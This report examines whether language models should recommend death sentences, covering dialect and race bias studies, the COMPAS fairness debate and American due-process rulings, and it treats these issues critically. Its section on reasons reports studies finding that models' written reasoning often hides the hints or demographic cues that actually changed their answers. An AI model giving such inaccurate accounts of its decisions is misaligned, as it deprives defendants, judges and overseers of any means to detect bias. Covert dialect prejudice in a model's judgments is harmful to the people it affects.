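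Scott Phillips and Justin Marceau checked which defendants in Baldus's cases were eventually executed. According to the Death Penalty Information Center's *35 Years After McCleskey v. Kemp*, they found that Georgia was 17 times more likely to execute people convicted of killing white victims than people convicted of killing Black victims. The raw ratio for death sentences was 11 to 1, so appeals did not narrow the gap.

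### Dialect and death sentences in older models

In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) ran the best-known test of whether language models treat defendants equally. They studied African American English, a variety of English with its own grammar that many Black Americans speak. They paired each of 2,019 tweets written in it with a translation into standard English, so that "I be so happy when I wake up" became "I am so happy when I wake up". They also used 2,000 unpaired tweets in each variety. The prompts never mentioned race.

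In one experiment, the prompt described a trial for an unspecified crime in which the defendant's tweet was the only evidence. The researchers compared the probabilities the model gave to conviction and acquittal. In another, the defendant had committed first-degree murder, and the choice was between a life sentence and a death sentence. The percentages show how often the model gave the harsher outcome the higher probability.

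| Harsher outcome | African American English | Standard English |
|---|---|---|
| Conviction | 68.7% | 62.1% |
| Death sentence | 27.7% | 22.8% |

The researchers tested twelve versions of GPT-2, RoBERTa, T5, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, all since replaced by newer models. The gap in death sentences appeared in every model except T5, and one of T5's smaller versions accounted for that exception. Tests with Appalachian English and garbled text suggested that the models were not simply reacting against dialects or bad spelling in general.

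Unlike a trial, the experiment included no evidence about the crime, no mitigating evidence and nobody to argue either side. The tweets had nothing to do with murder, and the models did not write judgments. The design is a good test of whether dialect has any effect, but it is a poor guide to how large that effect would be in a case file of several thousand pages. The effect might disappear among the other evidence, or it might grow, because a capital file often contains long police interviews and recorded jail calls in the defendant's own words.

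When Hofmann and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 directly about African Americans, the models produced only flattering adjectives, such as "brilliant", but when the only cue was dialect, the adjectives were all negative, such as "lazy". Both models had been trained on human ratings of their answers. The most important result for later models comes from a comparison with GPT-3, which had not. It suggested that this training had improved what the models produced about race when a prompt named it, but had no clear effect on their response to dialect. Larger models processed the dialect better and showed more of the hidden prejudice.

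### Newer tests of race and dialect

Nobody appears to have published a rerun of the death-sentence experiment on models from 2025 or 2026. But several teams have used related methods on newer models and again found prejudice against the dialect. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026) gave 19 models pairs of short texts with the same content in the two varieties, and collected more than 144,000 ratings. All 19 rated the writers of African American English as less professional and less educated. *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (2026) tested models from ten institutions and countries on housing scenarios, and found they linked the dialect with words such as "shady" and "aggressive".

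A juror or judge who thought a defendant shady and aggressive would probably lean towards a heavier sentence. A model might too, but these studies measured ratings and word probabilities, not penalties. One likely cause of the differences they found is that training data contains few examples of African American English. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) cites estimates that the dialect makes up between 0.007% and 0.18% of the documents in major training collections, partly because the filters developers use to clean the data remove it disproportionately.

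Tests that name a person's race find much smaller effects. In *Auditing demographic bias in AI-based emergency police dispatch* (2026), eleven models decided how urgently to send police to an incident. Describing the suspect as a Black man made no measurable difference in three of five scenarios. It slightly raised the urgency when an English-speaking caller reported an aggressive drunk outside a bar, and lowered it for seven of the eleven models in the most racially loaded scenario. This fits what Hofmann and colleagues found about overt and hidden bias. A court could therefore test a model by typing "Black" and "white" into a case file, find almost no difference, and miss a hidden bias.

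Asking a model to imitate a varied jury could reintroduce human favouritism. In *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?*, Wu (2026) had models play jurors with different backgrounds and political views in controversial American criminal cases. The simulated jurors were generally harsher towards defendants from an opposite background and more lenient towards those like themselves.

### Sixty-five attributes in Chinese cases

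In *LLMs on Trial*, Hu, Xue and colleagues (2025) ran the broadest test on criminal sentences. They started with 1,100 Chinese court judgments in which legal experts had marked the passages stating particular facts. They changed one fact at a time, which gave 177,100 versions of the cases, and asked models for the penalty.

The changes covered 65 attributes. Some were traits of the defendant or victim, such as sex, ethnicity, wealth and sexual orientation. Others were features of the proceedings, such as the judge's age, the level of the court and whether the trial was broadcast online. The researchers dropped cases in which the attribute might be legally relevant, such as bribery cases when varying the defendant's occupation.

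The study tested 16 models, mostly small or medium-sized ones that did not write out long reasoning before answering. Fifteen ran at a temperature of zero in the main test. On average, changing an attribute changed the model's answer in more than 15% of cases. This figure is hard to interpret on its own, because some answers would have changed between runs anyway and the measure counts any change at all.

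The measure of bias addresses this by testing whether the changes lean in one direction. The researchers estimated each attribute's effect on the length of the prison term while holding the rest of the case constant. They made 96 such comparisons per model. If a model ignored every attribute, about five of the 96 would still look significant by chance at the usual threshold of 5%. Fourteen of the 15 models had too many significant effects for chance to explain. The defendant's wealth had a significant effect in 10 of 13 models, and the victim's age in only one.

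Where the researchers could compare the models with Chinese courts, both tended to show the same biases. Women received lighter sentences, as they did in Mesch's test of six chatbots, and people with rural household registration received heavier ones. Models whose sentences were closer to the courts' also tended to be more biased. With so few models this is only a correlation, but it is what one would expect if models learn to imitate biased courts. A developer who rewards a model for agreeing with past judgments, as Chen and colleagues did, may be training it to reproduce the same disparities.

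A third measure was whether the models' errors were larger for some groups than for others, and 14 of the 15 models failed that too. Overall, the average proposal differed from the real sentence by almost 65 months, and the average percentage error was 219%. A proposal that is too low can be off by at most 100%, so some proposals must have been more than three times as long as the real sentence.

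Raising the temperature to 1 made the answers less consistent and reduced the number of significant biases. Hu and colleagues think that randomness may hide bias, which seems right, because noisier answers do not make an unfair model fair. They found no significant advantage for newer models, larger ones, or those from either China or the United States. A reasoning model from DeepSeek did not do significantly better either, though the systems on sale in late 2026 are much stronger than any in the test. The number of significant effects is also a poor guide to how many months each attribute added, and none of the results concerns a death sentence.

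### Sympathy for victims and respect for prestige

*Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* (Liu, 2026), a small study, found that models did better than people on some biases. Liu tested five models from 2025: Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek V3.1, and the Instant and Thinking versions of ChatGPT 5. Liu gave them short invented cases, collected up to ten valid answers to each prompt, and compared the averages with earlier results from people.

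| What changed | Effect on people | Effect on models |
|---|---|---|
| A classmate breaks a student's iPad | Her moral character rises 0.5 points out of 9 | Rises 0.5 to 1.9 points |
| The employer accused of discrimination is prestigious | Damages 3 times as high | About 1.6 to 3 times as high |
| The embezzler is a doctor, not a receptionist | Sentence 8 months longer | From 3 months shorter to 13 months longer |
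| The expert witness is from Ohio State, not Yale | Death sentence 1.5 points likelier out of 10 | 0.1 to 0.6 points likelier |

Being a victim is not evidence of a person's character, so the models were at least as biased as people on the first test. This could matter in a capital case, where the victim's apparent goodness may make the crime seem worse. People in an earlier experiment thought less of a sexual assault victim if she had at first consented to intimacy, but the two versions of ChatGPT, the only models that answered both forms of that question, gave her the highest possible score either way.

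Prestige generally affected the models less than it affected people, with DeepSeek's longer sentence for the doctor as the clearest exception. The result on expert witnesses, the only one about death sentences, is less impressive than it looks. The human figure comes from a 1996 experiment in which mock jurors heard complex scientific testimony in a civil case about chemical exposure, so it is a weak benchmark for a capital trial. The models' individual ratings of how likely a death sentence was also ranged from 3 to 9 out of 10, and that variation might reasonably worry a defendant more than the influence of the expert's university.

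### Why leaving race out is not enough

If courts deleted race from the file before giving it to a model, many other cues would remain, including names, addresses, schools, relatives, and the defendant's way of speaking, which was enough to change the results in Hofmann's experiment.

A model can treat Black and white defendants unequally without connecting these details with race. Suppose a city has two districts with 100 defendants each. In the first, 80 are Black and 20 are white, and in the second the numbers are reversed. A model that adds a year to the sentence of everyone from the first district will add an average of 0.8 years for Black defendants and 0.2 years for white ones. A test that changed only the stated race in each file would miss this difference, because the model's sentences would stay the same.

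A criminal record raises a harder problem because the law treats it as relevant. If police patrol one neighbourhood more heavily, its residents will have more arrests and convictions on record for the same behaviour. A model that weighs records the same way for everyone will reproduce that difference in its recommendations.

Deleting everything that correlates with race would delete much of the defence. Poverty, a violent neighbourhood and a bad school may be mitigating evidence. In *McCleskey* the U.S. Supreme Court restated the rule that a state cannot stop sentencers from considering any relevant circumstance that might persuade them not to impose a death sentence. A defendant may also want to talk about race directly, for example to describe how racist abuse affected his childhood.

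### Two kinds of fairness that conflict

There is also no single measure of fairness, as the argument over COMPAS risk scores showed. In 2016 journalists at ProPublica examined the scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida. Among people who did not reoffend, about 45% of Black defendants had received a medium or high score, compared with about 24% of white defendants. The company behind COMPAS replied, also correctly, that a given score meant roughly the same chance of reoffending for both groups.

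ProPublica's measure is the false-positive rate, the share of people who would not reoffend whom the tool labels high risk. The company's measure is close to what statisticians call calibration, which requires that people with the same label be equally likely to reoffend, whatever their group. An invented example shows how a tool can treat groups equally by one measure but not the other. A tool labels everyone in two groups of 1,000 people as either high or low risk. In both groups, 60% of the people labelled high risk reoffend, as do 20% of those labelled low risk, so the tool is equally calibrated. But the base rate of reoffending is 50% in group A and 30% in group B.

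| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled high risk | 750 | 250 |
| of whom do not reoffend | 300 | 100 |
| Labelled low risk | 250 | 750 |
| of whom do not reoffend | 200 | 600 |
| False-positive rate | 300 / 500 = 60% | 100 / 700 = 14% |

Nobody has to treat group A unfairly for this to happen. If the labels mean the same thing in both groups, the tool must label more of group A as high risk to match its higher base rate. With a base rate b, the share labelled high risk is

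h = (b − 0.2) / (0.6 − 0.2)

and since 40% of those people do not reoffend,

false-positive rate = 0.4h / (1 − b)

As b rises, the top of this fraction grows and the bottom shrinks, so the false-positive rate must rise too. The rate can be equal across groups only if their base rates are equal or the high-risk label is never wrong.

A court could insist on equal false-positive rates. If it randomly relabelled high-risk people in group A as low risk until that group's false-positive rate fell to 14%, about 48% of the people labelled low risk in group A would reoffend, against 20% in group B. The same label would then mean a different risk in each group. Scores with more than two levels leave more room for adjustment, but in 2016 Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved that even these scores cannot be calibrated and also balance both kinds of error between groups unless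 prediction is perfect or the base rates are equal.

More data cannot settle which kind of fairness should take priority. In a Texas capital trial, where jurors must predict whether the defendant would be violent, equal false-positive rates would give people who are not dangerous the same risk of being mislabelled whatever their group, while calibration would make the label equally reliable for each group. The base rates are also open to dispute because the Broward data count arrests, not crimes.

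### Are models easier to audit than juries?

Supporters of models can reply that people can at least measure a model's bias and correct it. This is a good argument, as *McCleskey* shows. Nobody could ask McCleskey's jury to decide his case again with a Black police officer as the victim. If a model had recommended his sentence, his lawyers could have run the same file a thousand times with a white victim and a thousand times with a Black victim, then compared the results. That would be evidence about his own case, which the Supreme Court said he lacked. Federal law requires each capital juror to sign a certificate that race played no part in the decision, but a test like this would reveal far more about whether it did.

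It might not have won the case. The court asked for proof of a discriminatory purpose. It is unclear whether a model can have such a purpose in the legal sense, and a judge who relied on the model in good faith would not have one.

An auditor has to test the exact version, prompt and settings that the court uses, repeat the work whenever the supplier changes any of them, and measure how much the answers vary between identical runs. The audit also needs many different cases, because repeated runs of one file show only how the model handles that file. An auditor comparing two separate sets of cases would need about 1,200 in each to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap as large as the one in Hofmann's experiment (27.7% against 22.8%). Matched pairs would reduce that number, but the cases would have to be realistic capital files, preferably ones where the sentence could go either way, and the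 auditor would have to vary the victim's race as well as the defendant's.

The result of a bias test can also depend on which cue signals group membership. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) describes an experiment in which Tonneau and colleagues used 14.8 million prompts and found that different signals of the same group membership could produce biases of different sizes, and even in opposite directions. It also describes an experiment in which Vohra and Ravikiran changed only the names in job, loan and medical cases. None of their 36 planned comparisons showed a reliable effect, but asking for a ranking instead of a rating mattered about as much as the names did. A supplier could therefore pass an audit by choosing a cue or format that shows little bias.

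Bias is harder to correct than to measure. Training on human ratings reduced the bias that people had thought to look for, but not the bias against dialect. A correction can also go too far. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) found that models choosing between job applicants favoured non-white candidates when the advertisement used inclusive language and penalised them when it stressed cultural fit. A general instruction to treat non-white candidates more favourably would reduce the bias against them in the second case but increase the bias towards them in the first.

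Even good evidence of bias helps a defendant only if a court will act on it. California's Racial Justice Act rejects the rule in *McCleskey* and allows defendants to rely on statistics. *Can LLMs Synthesize Court-Ready Statistical Evidence?* (Komarla, 2026) reports that a state committee found only three cases in which a trial court had held a hearing on such a claim and ruled on its merits. The defendants lost two, after judges rejected the expert's method and faulted the defence for not naming people whom prosecutors had charged differently for similar conduct. Many public defenders cannot afford a statistician. Komarla's remedy is a free platform that calculates disparities from 95,000 prison records with ordinary software and uses GPT-5-mini only to write up the results. Human evaluators gave those reports 0.61 out of 1 for explaining the limits of the sample size.

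An audit of the model also misses whatever happened before the case reached it. In Baldus's raw figures, prosecutors sought death against 70% of Black defendants charged with killing white people and 32% of white defendants charged with the same. Of the defendants in each group who then faced a possible death sentence, about 31% and 25% respectively were sentenced to death, a much smaller difference. If a model had replaced the jury and recommended death in 25% of the cases where prosecutors sought it, whoever the defendant and victim were, about 17.5% of the Black defendants charged with killing white people would still have been sentenced to death, against 8% of the white defendants and fewer than 4% of the Black defendants charged with killing Black people. These figures are not adjusted for the gravity of the crimes, but they show how much of a disparity can come from the prosecutor's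 decision to seek death.

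## What does due process require of a machine's recommendation?

A defendant who suspects that a model's recommendation is biased or mistaken needs a way to find the fault and make a court act on it. Due process, the legal guarantee of a fair procedure, applies to sentencing, but for a long time American courts required few protections at that stage. In *Williams v. New York* (1949), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld a death sentence that a judge had imposed even though the jury had recommended life in prison. The judge had relied partly on a probation report that linked Samuel Williams to thirty burglaries of which he had not been convicted. Later rulings gave capital defendants much more protection.

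No appeal court is known to have reviewed a death sentence that a language model recommended, so applying those rulings to such a sentence is an inference. In a hypothetical case, a jury has convicted Reed, aged 22, of shooting a shopkeeper during a robbery. Before the court sentences him, a language model reads his file and recommends death.

### Notice of what the court has seen

Daniel Gardner killed his wife in Florida in 1973, and the jury at his penalty hearing advised a life sentence. The trial judge instead sentenced him to death, saying he relied partly on a probation report that neither side's lawyers had seen in full. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Gardner v. Florida* (1977), Justice John Paul Stevens concluded that this violated due process because Gardner had "no opportunity to deny or explain" information that contributed to his death sentence. Stevens rejected Florida's arguments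 that sources would stop talking to probation officers unless promised secrecy, and that judges could be trusted to handle the material responsibly. A case note on *Gardner v. Florida* interprets the ruling as a ban on death sentences that rest on undisclosed reports, with narrow exceptions.

Suppose the prompt in Reed's case includes a probation officer's confidential note that he belongs to a gang, and his lawyers see only the model's recommendation. The court has then used secret information against him, just as Gardner's judge did, even though the information passed through a model. To avoid this, the court would have to give the defence the prompt, every document attached to it, the model's version and settings, and the answer from every run.

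Information the model absorbed in training is harder to disclose. If its training data included a newspaper story that wrongly blamed Reed for an earlier shooting, the story might affect the recommendation, and neither the court nor the supplier could be sure whether it had. Judges have also read many things over their lives that they don't disclose, and nothing in *Gardner* requires them to. But lawyers can ask a judge whether she has read about the defendant, and she can step aside if she has. A model's answer to the same question would be unreliable, because the model has no dependable record of which texts shaped its output.

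The defence also needs to know whether the court used a model. The two California counties that are testing Learned Hand require disclosure only when AI has written an entire document, so a judge there could read a generated summary of Reed's childhood without telling anyone.

### A chance to contest it

Disclosure does little good if the defence cannot test what it receives. The best-known American case about this concerns a risk score. In 2013 police in La Crosse, Wisconsin, stopped Eric Loomis in a car used in a drive-by shooting. He denied involvement in the shooting and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing from an officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The pre-sentence report included his COMPAS scores, which were high on all three risk scales. The judge mentioned the scores when he ruled out probation, and sentenced Loomis to six years in prison.

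Loomis argued on appeal that he could not challenge the accuracy of the scores because the company treated its method of weighing the answers as a trade secret. He also argued that a score drawn from data about groups denied him an individualised sentence, and that the software should not have taken his sex into account.

The Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected all three of Loomis's due process arguments in *State v. Loomis* (2016). Justice Ann Walsh Bradley reasoned that Loomis could see his scores and could check the answers behind them, which came from him and from public records. She accepted that including sex could make the predictions more accurate, and found no proof that the judge had relied on it. The trial judge also said he would have imposed the same sentence without the scores. The U.S. Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017.

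The Wisconsin court did limit how judges may use risk scores. A judge may not use a score to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, may not treat it as the deciding factor, and must give reasons for the sentence that are independent of it. A judge may still use it for other questions, such as the conditions of supervision. Any pre-sentence report with COMPAS scores must also include written warnings, most of which would apply even more strongly to a language model.

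| Warning about COMPAS | How it would apply to a penalty proposed by a language model |
|---|---|
| The company keeps its method secret, so nobody outside can say how the software weighs each factor | Even publishing the model's internal values would not explain the penalty |
| The scores use group data and identify high-risk groups, not a particular high-risk person | The output depends on patterns across the training text, and nobody can name the comparison group |
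| Some studies suggest that the scores disproportionately rate minority offenders as high-risk | Tests of older models found harsher outcomes for some groups |
| Nobody had checked the tool on Wisconsin's own population, and it needs regular updating | Nobody has a set of correct penalties to check against, and the supplier may replace the model |
| Its makers designed it to help prison authorities, not sentencing judges | Developers of general-purpose models designed them for neither |

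A 2017 comment in the *Harvard Law Review* argued that such warnings were unlikely to make judges more sceptical, since they do not indicate how strong the criticisms are. The reasoning on accuracy is also weak, because a defendant who confirms that every answer on the form is correct still doesn't know whether the formula weights them sensibly. Even finding a wrong answer may not help much. Glenn Rodríguez, a New York prisoner who was denied parole in 2016, found a mistake in his COMPAS form but could not show how much it had raised his score, because the weights were secret.

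The reasoning in *Loomis* does not extend easily to a model that proposes a penalty. The court accepted risk scores because they have a narrow purpose and leave the severity of the sentence to the judge. A model that recommends death for Reed is recommending how severe his sentence should be, which Wisconsin judges may not use a score to decide. Loomis was also sentenced to six years in prison, in a state without the death penalty, and the U.S. Supreme Court has repeatedly required more reliable procedures when the penalty is death.

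Judges already hear proposals about severity from prosecutors and, in many places, probation officers, and nobody thinks this unfair. Supporters of a model's recommendation can reasonably point to this practice, but the defence can question a probation officer and find out that he misread a hospital record or had never met Reed's family. Asking a model why it recommended death produces new text, drawn from a new set of probabilities, rather than a record of how it reached the first answer.

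Trade secrecy also matters differently for a language model. The COMPAS scale for violent reoffending is a short weighted sum, so anyone with the weights could recalculate Loomis's score by hand. A language model has billions of internal values, and a lawyer who received all of them would learn almost nothing about why it recommended death for Reed. The defence would learn more by running the same version of the model itself. It could delete the gang note, restore a school report that the summary left out, and count how often the recommendation changed. A supplier could allow this without revealing its trade secrets.

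Other courts have given defendants more access than *Loomis* did. In *State v. Walls* (2017), a Kansas appeal court held that a judge had denied due process by refusing to let a defendant see his full risk assessment. In *State v. Pickett* (2021), a New Jersey appeal court ordered prosecutors to let defence experts inspect, in confidence, the source code of TrueAllele, a program that interprets mixed DNA samples. If a company will not accept such terms, a court can choose another supplier or do without the model.

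### Reliable information

False facts are the simplest problem. In *Johnson v. Mississippi* (1988), the U.S. Supreme Court overturned a death sentence because the jury had relied on an earlier conviction that a New York court had since set aside. If a model's summary attributed someone else's conviction to a defendant and the jury relied on it, his lawyers could make much the same argument, but only if they noticed the error.

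*State v. Horcasitas* (2026) raised a new kind of problem, the use of an AI likeness of the victim at sentencing. Gabriel Horcasitas shot Christopher Pelkey at a red light in Arizona in 2021, and a jury convicted him of manslaughter. For the sentencing hearing, Pelkey's sister, Stacey Wales, wrote a statement in her brother's voice. ABC News' *AI-generated video gave victim a voice at his killer's sentencing in Arizona* describes how her husband and a friend then built a speaking likeness of him from one photograph and a video clip. The likeness introduced itself as an AI recreation and told Horcasitas that it believed in forgiveness.

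Judge Todd Lang said "I loved that AI" and called the forgiveness genuine. He sentenced Horcasitas to ten and a half years, although prosecutors had asked for nine and the defence for seven. Mealey's *Admissibility Of AI Video Of Homicide Victim At Issue In Arizona Appeal* (2026) reports that, on appeal, the State and the family argued that the video was clearly the sister's work and no different from other videos that families show.

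On 30 September 2026 the Arizona Court of Appeals upheld the conviction but vacated the sentence. ABC15's *Arizona appeals court throws out sentence* explains that victims have a right to speak at sentencing in Arizona, but the judges held that this right does not override due process and that information used at sentencing must still be minimally reliable. They accepted the real footage of Pelkey in the video but objected to invented statements presented as his own. Openly labelling the video as artificial did not solve this, as Brown (2026) notes in *AI gave manslaughter victim a voice but made his killer’s sentencing unfair*. The judges wrote, "No disclaimer could cure that error" (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *AI Victim Video Voids Arizona Manslaughter Sentence*, 2026).

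The finding that the video harmed Horcasitas is open to question. The figure forgave him, and Lang remarked that he had not heard it ask for the maximum, so if the video had any effect, one might expect a shorter sentence. Yet Lang imposed the longest term available. The appeal judges admitted that they could not tell exactly how the video had influenced him, but they had no doubt that it had. Prosecutors may have a chance to dispute that conclusion, as KJZZ's *AI video of his victim played during trial* (2026) reported on 30 October that they were appealing to the Arizona Supreme Court. There is no public sign of a decision since.

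If the ruling stands, labelling generated material will not be enough to make it acceptable when it attributes to a real person words they never said. A synthetic statement by the shopkeeper whom Reed killed would have this defect, and so might a model's summary that rewrote Reed's confession in the first person with phrases he never used. A synthetic victim who asked for a death sentence would also be unacceptable because the U.S. Supreme Court confirmed in *Bosse v. Oklahoma* (2016) that relatives in a capital trial may describe their loss but may not say what sentence they want.

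*Horcasitas* did not decide whether a court may consult a language model about the penalty. A person wrote the script in that case, and a court that openly presents a recommendation as a machine's is not passing it off as any person's words. The ruling also does not restrict the content of the statement. Wales told 404 Media, a technology news site, that she was prepared to read the same words herself at the new hearing.

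A month later, another Arizona judge, Daniel Fenzel, released a drunk-driving suspect because he could not tell whether software had written some of the factual claims in the arrest report, and so could not find probable cause (WOKV, *DUI suspect released after officer used AI in arrest report*). A state trooper had used software called Truleo AI to help write the report, which ended with a note that said so. The police department says that troopers must check every draft against their body-camera video. Fenzel's concern would apply equally to a generated summary of a psychiatric report. A court could largely meet that concern by attaching the original report and linking each statement in the summary to a page.

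Some information is unacceptable even if it is accurate. In 1997 a Texas jury had to decide whether Duane Buck, a Black man who had killed two people, was likely to be violent in future. His own lawyer called a psychologist, Walter Quijano, who thought Buck probably would not be. But Quijano's report listed Buck's race as a factor that made violence more likely. The jury sentenced Buck to death. In *Buck v. Davis* (2017), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled for Buck, six to two. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that no competent defence lawyer would have introduced such evidence, and that the law punishes people "for what they do, not who they are". He also worried that jurors would treat an expert's claim as hard statistical evidence on a question they could otherwise only guess at.

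If the model's answer stated that Reed was more dangerous because he was Black, *Buck* would give his lawyers a very strong argument. The Court formally ruled on the failings of Buck's lawyer, but in its reasoning it also condemned the evidence itself. *Buck* would help much less if Reed's dialect had raised the probability of a death recommendation without any mention of race in the answer, as happened in Hofmann's experiment. Quijano had written the word "race" in his report, which gave Buck's lawyers something to challenge on appeal.

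### Attention to the individual

In 1972 the U.S. Supreme Court struck down the country's existing death penalty laws, largely because juries applied them erratically. North Carolina responded by making death mandatory for first-degree murder. The Court rejected that solution in *Woodson v. North Carolina* (1976). The lead opinion held that before imposing death, a court must consider the character of the individual offender and the circumstances of the particular offence. In *Mithu v. State of Punjab* (1983), India's Supreme Court likewise struck down a mandatory death penalty for murders committed by people serving life sentences.

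*Lockett v. Ohio* (1978) concerned an Ohio law that gave judges some choice in death penalty cases, but too little. Sandra Lockett, 21, had waited in a car while others robbed a pawnshop and one of them shot the owner. A judge could spare her only if the victim had encouraged the crime, if she had acted under duress or strong provocation, or if a mental illness or disability had largely caused the crime. Her minor role, her age and a psychologist's view that she could reform did not count by themselves. The Supreme Court held that a capital defendant may offer any aspect of their character, their record or the crime as a reason for a lesser sentence.

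A court could break both rules by how it writes the prompt. An instruction to recommend death whenever a robber kills would repeat North Carolina's mistake of making the death penalty mandatory, and a form that allowed only five mitigating factors would repeat Ohio's mistake of limiting which factors could be considered. Malaysia's sentencing tool could not satisfy *Lockett* because it uses only a short list of facts. A language model can, at least in principle, because the defence can add anything to the prompt that it can express in words.

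How the model uses the material is less clear. In *Eddings v. Oklahoma* (1982), the Supreme Court held that a judge may give mitigating evidence little weight but may not refuse to consider it. Reed's lawyers could test for something similar by running the file with and without the evidence of his childhood. If the probability of a death recommendation did not change for Reed or in a large set of similar files, they could argue that the model had in effect excluded the evidence. If it did change, the State could say that the model had taken his childhood into account, though a test cannot establish whether this amounts to consideration in the sense the Court meant.

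These rulings also conflict with consistency, the main argument for machine sentencing. Every fact that a defendant may raise is another reason why similar cases may end differently. Two justices who recognised this conflict drew opposite conclusions. In 1990 Antonin Scalia wrote that he would stop applying *Woodson* and *Lockett*, because they brought back the unpredictability that the Court had condemned in 1972. In 1994 Harry Blackmun decided that the death penalty could never be both consistent and fair to the individual, and that no court should impose it. A model could balance consistency against individual fairness more uniformly than juries do, but someone would still have to decide how much consistency to give up.

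### Reasons

American jurors do not have to explain why they chose death, although federal jurors must record which aggravating factors they found. An Indian judge must give "special reasons" for a death sentence. A language model produces reasons every time, at any length, but reasons help a defendant challenge a decision only if they reveal what influenced it.

Researchers can test whether a model's written reasoning reveals what influenced its answer by adding something to the prompt that changes the answer and checking whether the reasoning mentions it. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1 multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured one of the options. When the hint changed the answer, Claude's reasoning mentioned it only 25%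 of the time and DeepSeek's 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint usually argued for the hinted answer on other grounds.

Adam Karvonen and Samuel Marks (2025) found the same gap in a task closer to sentencing. When they asked several models to screen job applicants, using realistic details about the employer, the models favoured Black and female applicants, with differences in interview rates of up to 12%. Their written reasoning gave no sign that race or sex had mattered. In 2026 Iván Arcuschin and colleagues used an automated search to find factors that influenced models' decisions on hiring, loans and university admissions but did not appear in their reasoning. One was how formally an applicant wrote, which is close to dialect. Nobody seems to have run such a test on capital cases.

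METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, reported in 2025 that when a model had to work through several steps to use a hint, its written reasoning nearly always revealed that it had used the hint. Written reasoning may therefore be a good guide to a long calculation, such as the application of a sentencing guideline, but a poor guide to a simple influence, such as a name or an accent, that requires no calculation. Defendants worry most about these simple influences. The models tested in 2025 are now old. Several suppliers also show users only a summary of the reasoning, so the defence might not see the full text.

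In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), Duke University computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued that any explanation of an opaque model must be wrong in some cases, because an explanation that always matched the model could replace it. If the explanation is wrong in 10% of cases, nobody knows whether to trust it in the case at hand. She would instead use models simple enough for a person to follow from start to finish.

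Rudin disputes the common assumption that interpretable models are less accurate when the data consist of meaningful categories, and gives an example with three rules based on the Broward County records. The model predicts an arrest within two years if the person is a man aged 18 to 20, is aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, or has more than three earlier offences. Otherwise it predicts no arrest. These rules were about as accurate as COMPAS, and anyone who disagrees with them can identify exactly which part they dispute.

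Her argument is strong for risk scores, but it doesn't provide a usable model for capital sentencing. A list of rules short enough to follow could not cover everything that *Lockett* allows a defendant to raise, so the court would know the real reasons for a recommendation that neglected the individual. A language model can take in the whole story of Reed's life, but the reasons it gives may not be the real ones. Her argument supports using neither to choose a death sentence.

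Defenders of models reply that judges' written reasons may also be rationalisations, and they have good evidence. Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn (2016) gave 32 American federal judges 55 minutes to decide a realistic war-crimes appeal. They varied a precedent and how sympathetic the defendant seemed, which was legally irrelevant. The defendant's character affected the judges' decisions, but the precedent had no detectable effect. In their written reasons, the judges discussed precedent and policy and did not mention his character. When Eric Posner and Shivam Saran repeated the experiment with GPT-4o in 2025, the model followed the precedent, and the defendant's character did not noticeably affect its decisions.

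The experiment had only 32 judges, so it could have missed a modest effect of precedent. A capital defendant also may not want a model that ignores sympathy, since much mitigating evidence works by arousing it. Still, a court can't reject a model just because its reasons may be incomplete while assuming that a judge's are complete.

Written reasons are useful even when they don't fully explain a decision. A judge who finds that no lawful reason supports her first instinct may change her mind, and an appeal court can overturn a decision whose stated reasons are bad. A model's written reasons can serve some of these purposes if a judge checks them and adopts them as her own. They should not count as proof that race, dialect or a stray phrase in the prompt had no influence on the model's recommendation.

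### A decision by the people the law has chosen

An accurate, open and well-reasoned recommendation may still come from the wrong decision-maker. An Arizona jury convicted Timothy Ring of murder during the robbery of an armoured van, but did not decide that he had fired the shot. A judge later held a hearing without the jury, heard an accomplice name Ring as the gunman, found two aggravating factors and sentenced him to death. In *Ring v. Arizona* (2002), the U.S. Supreme Court held 7–2 that a defendant has a constitutional right to have a jury find any aggravating factor that makes a death sentence possible.

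Florida had kept a system in which the jury advised and the judge made the findings. Timothy Hurst's jury recommended death by seven votes to five for the killing of a colleague at a restaurant, and the judge then found the aggravating factors herself. The Supreme Court struck the system down in *Hurst v. Florida* (2016), writing that "A jury's mere recommendation is not enough."

Suppose Reed could face death only if the murder was "especially cruel", and the judge adopted the model's finding that it was. A death sentence would violate *Ring*, because neither a judge nor a machine may make that finding in the jury's place. If the jurors themselves found cruelty after reading the model's analysis, the sentence would appear to satisfy *Ring*, though the defence could still object to the analysis as evidence.

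*Ring* and *Hurst* do not require a jury to make the final choice between life and death. In *McKinney v. Arizona* (2020), the Court held that a jury need not weigh the aggravating and mitigating factors. Nebraska, for example, leaves the weighing to a panel of three judges. A model's recommendation to that panel would not violate *Ring* or *Hurst*. Any ban would have to come from other law, such as the statutes and guidelines in some places that require a human decision.

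*Caldwell v. Mississippi* (1985) protects jurors' sense of responsibility for a death sentence. The prosecutor had told the jurors that their decision was not final, because the state's highest court would review it automatically. The U.S. Supreme Court overturned the death sentence. It reasoned that jurors who think someone else bears the responsibility may choose death too easily, and that an appeal court, which does not see the witnesses, is badly placed to correct them.

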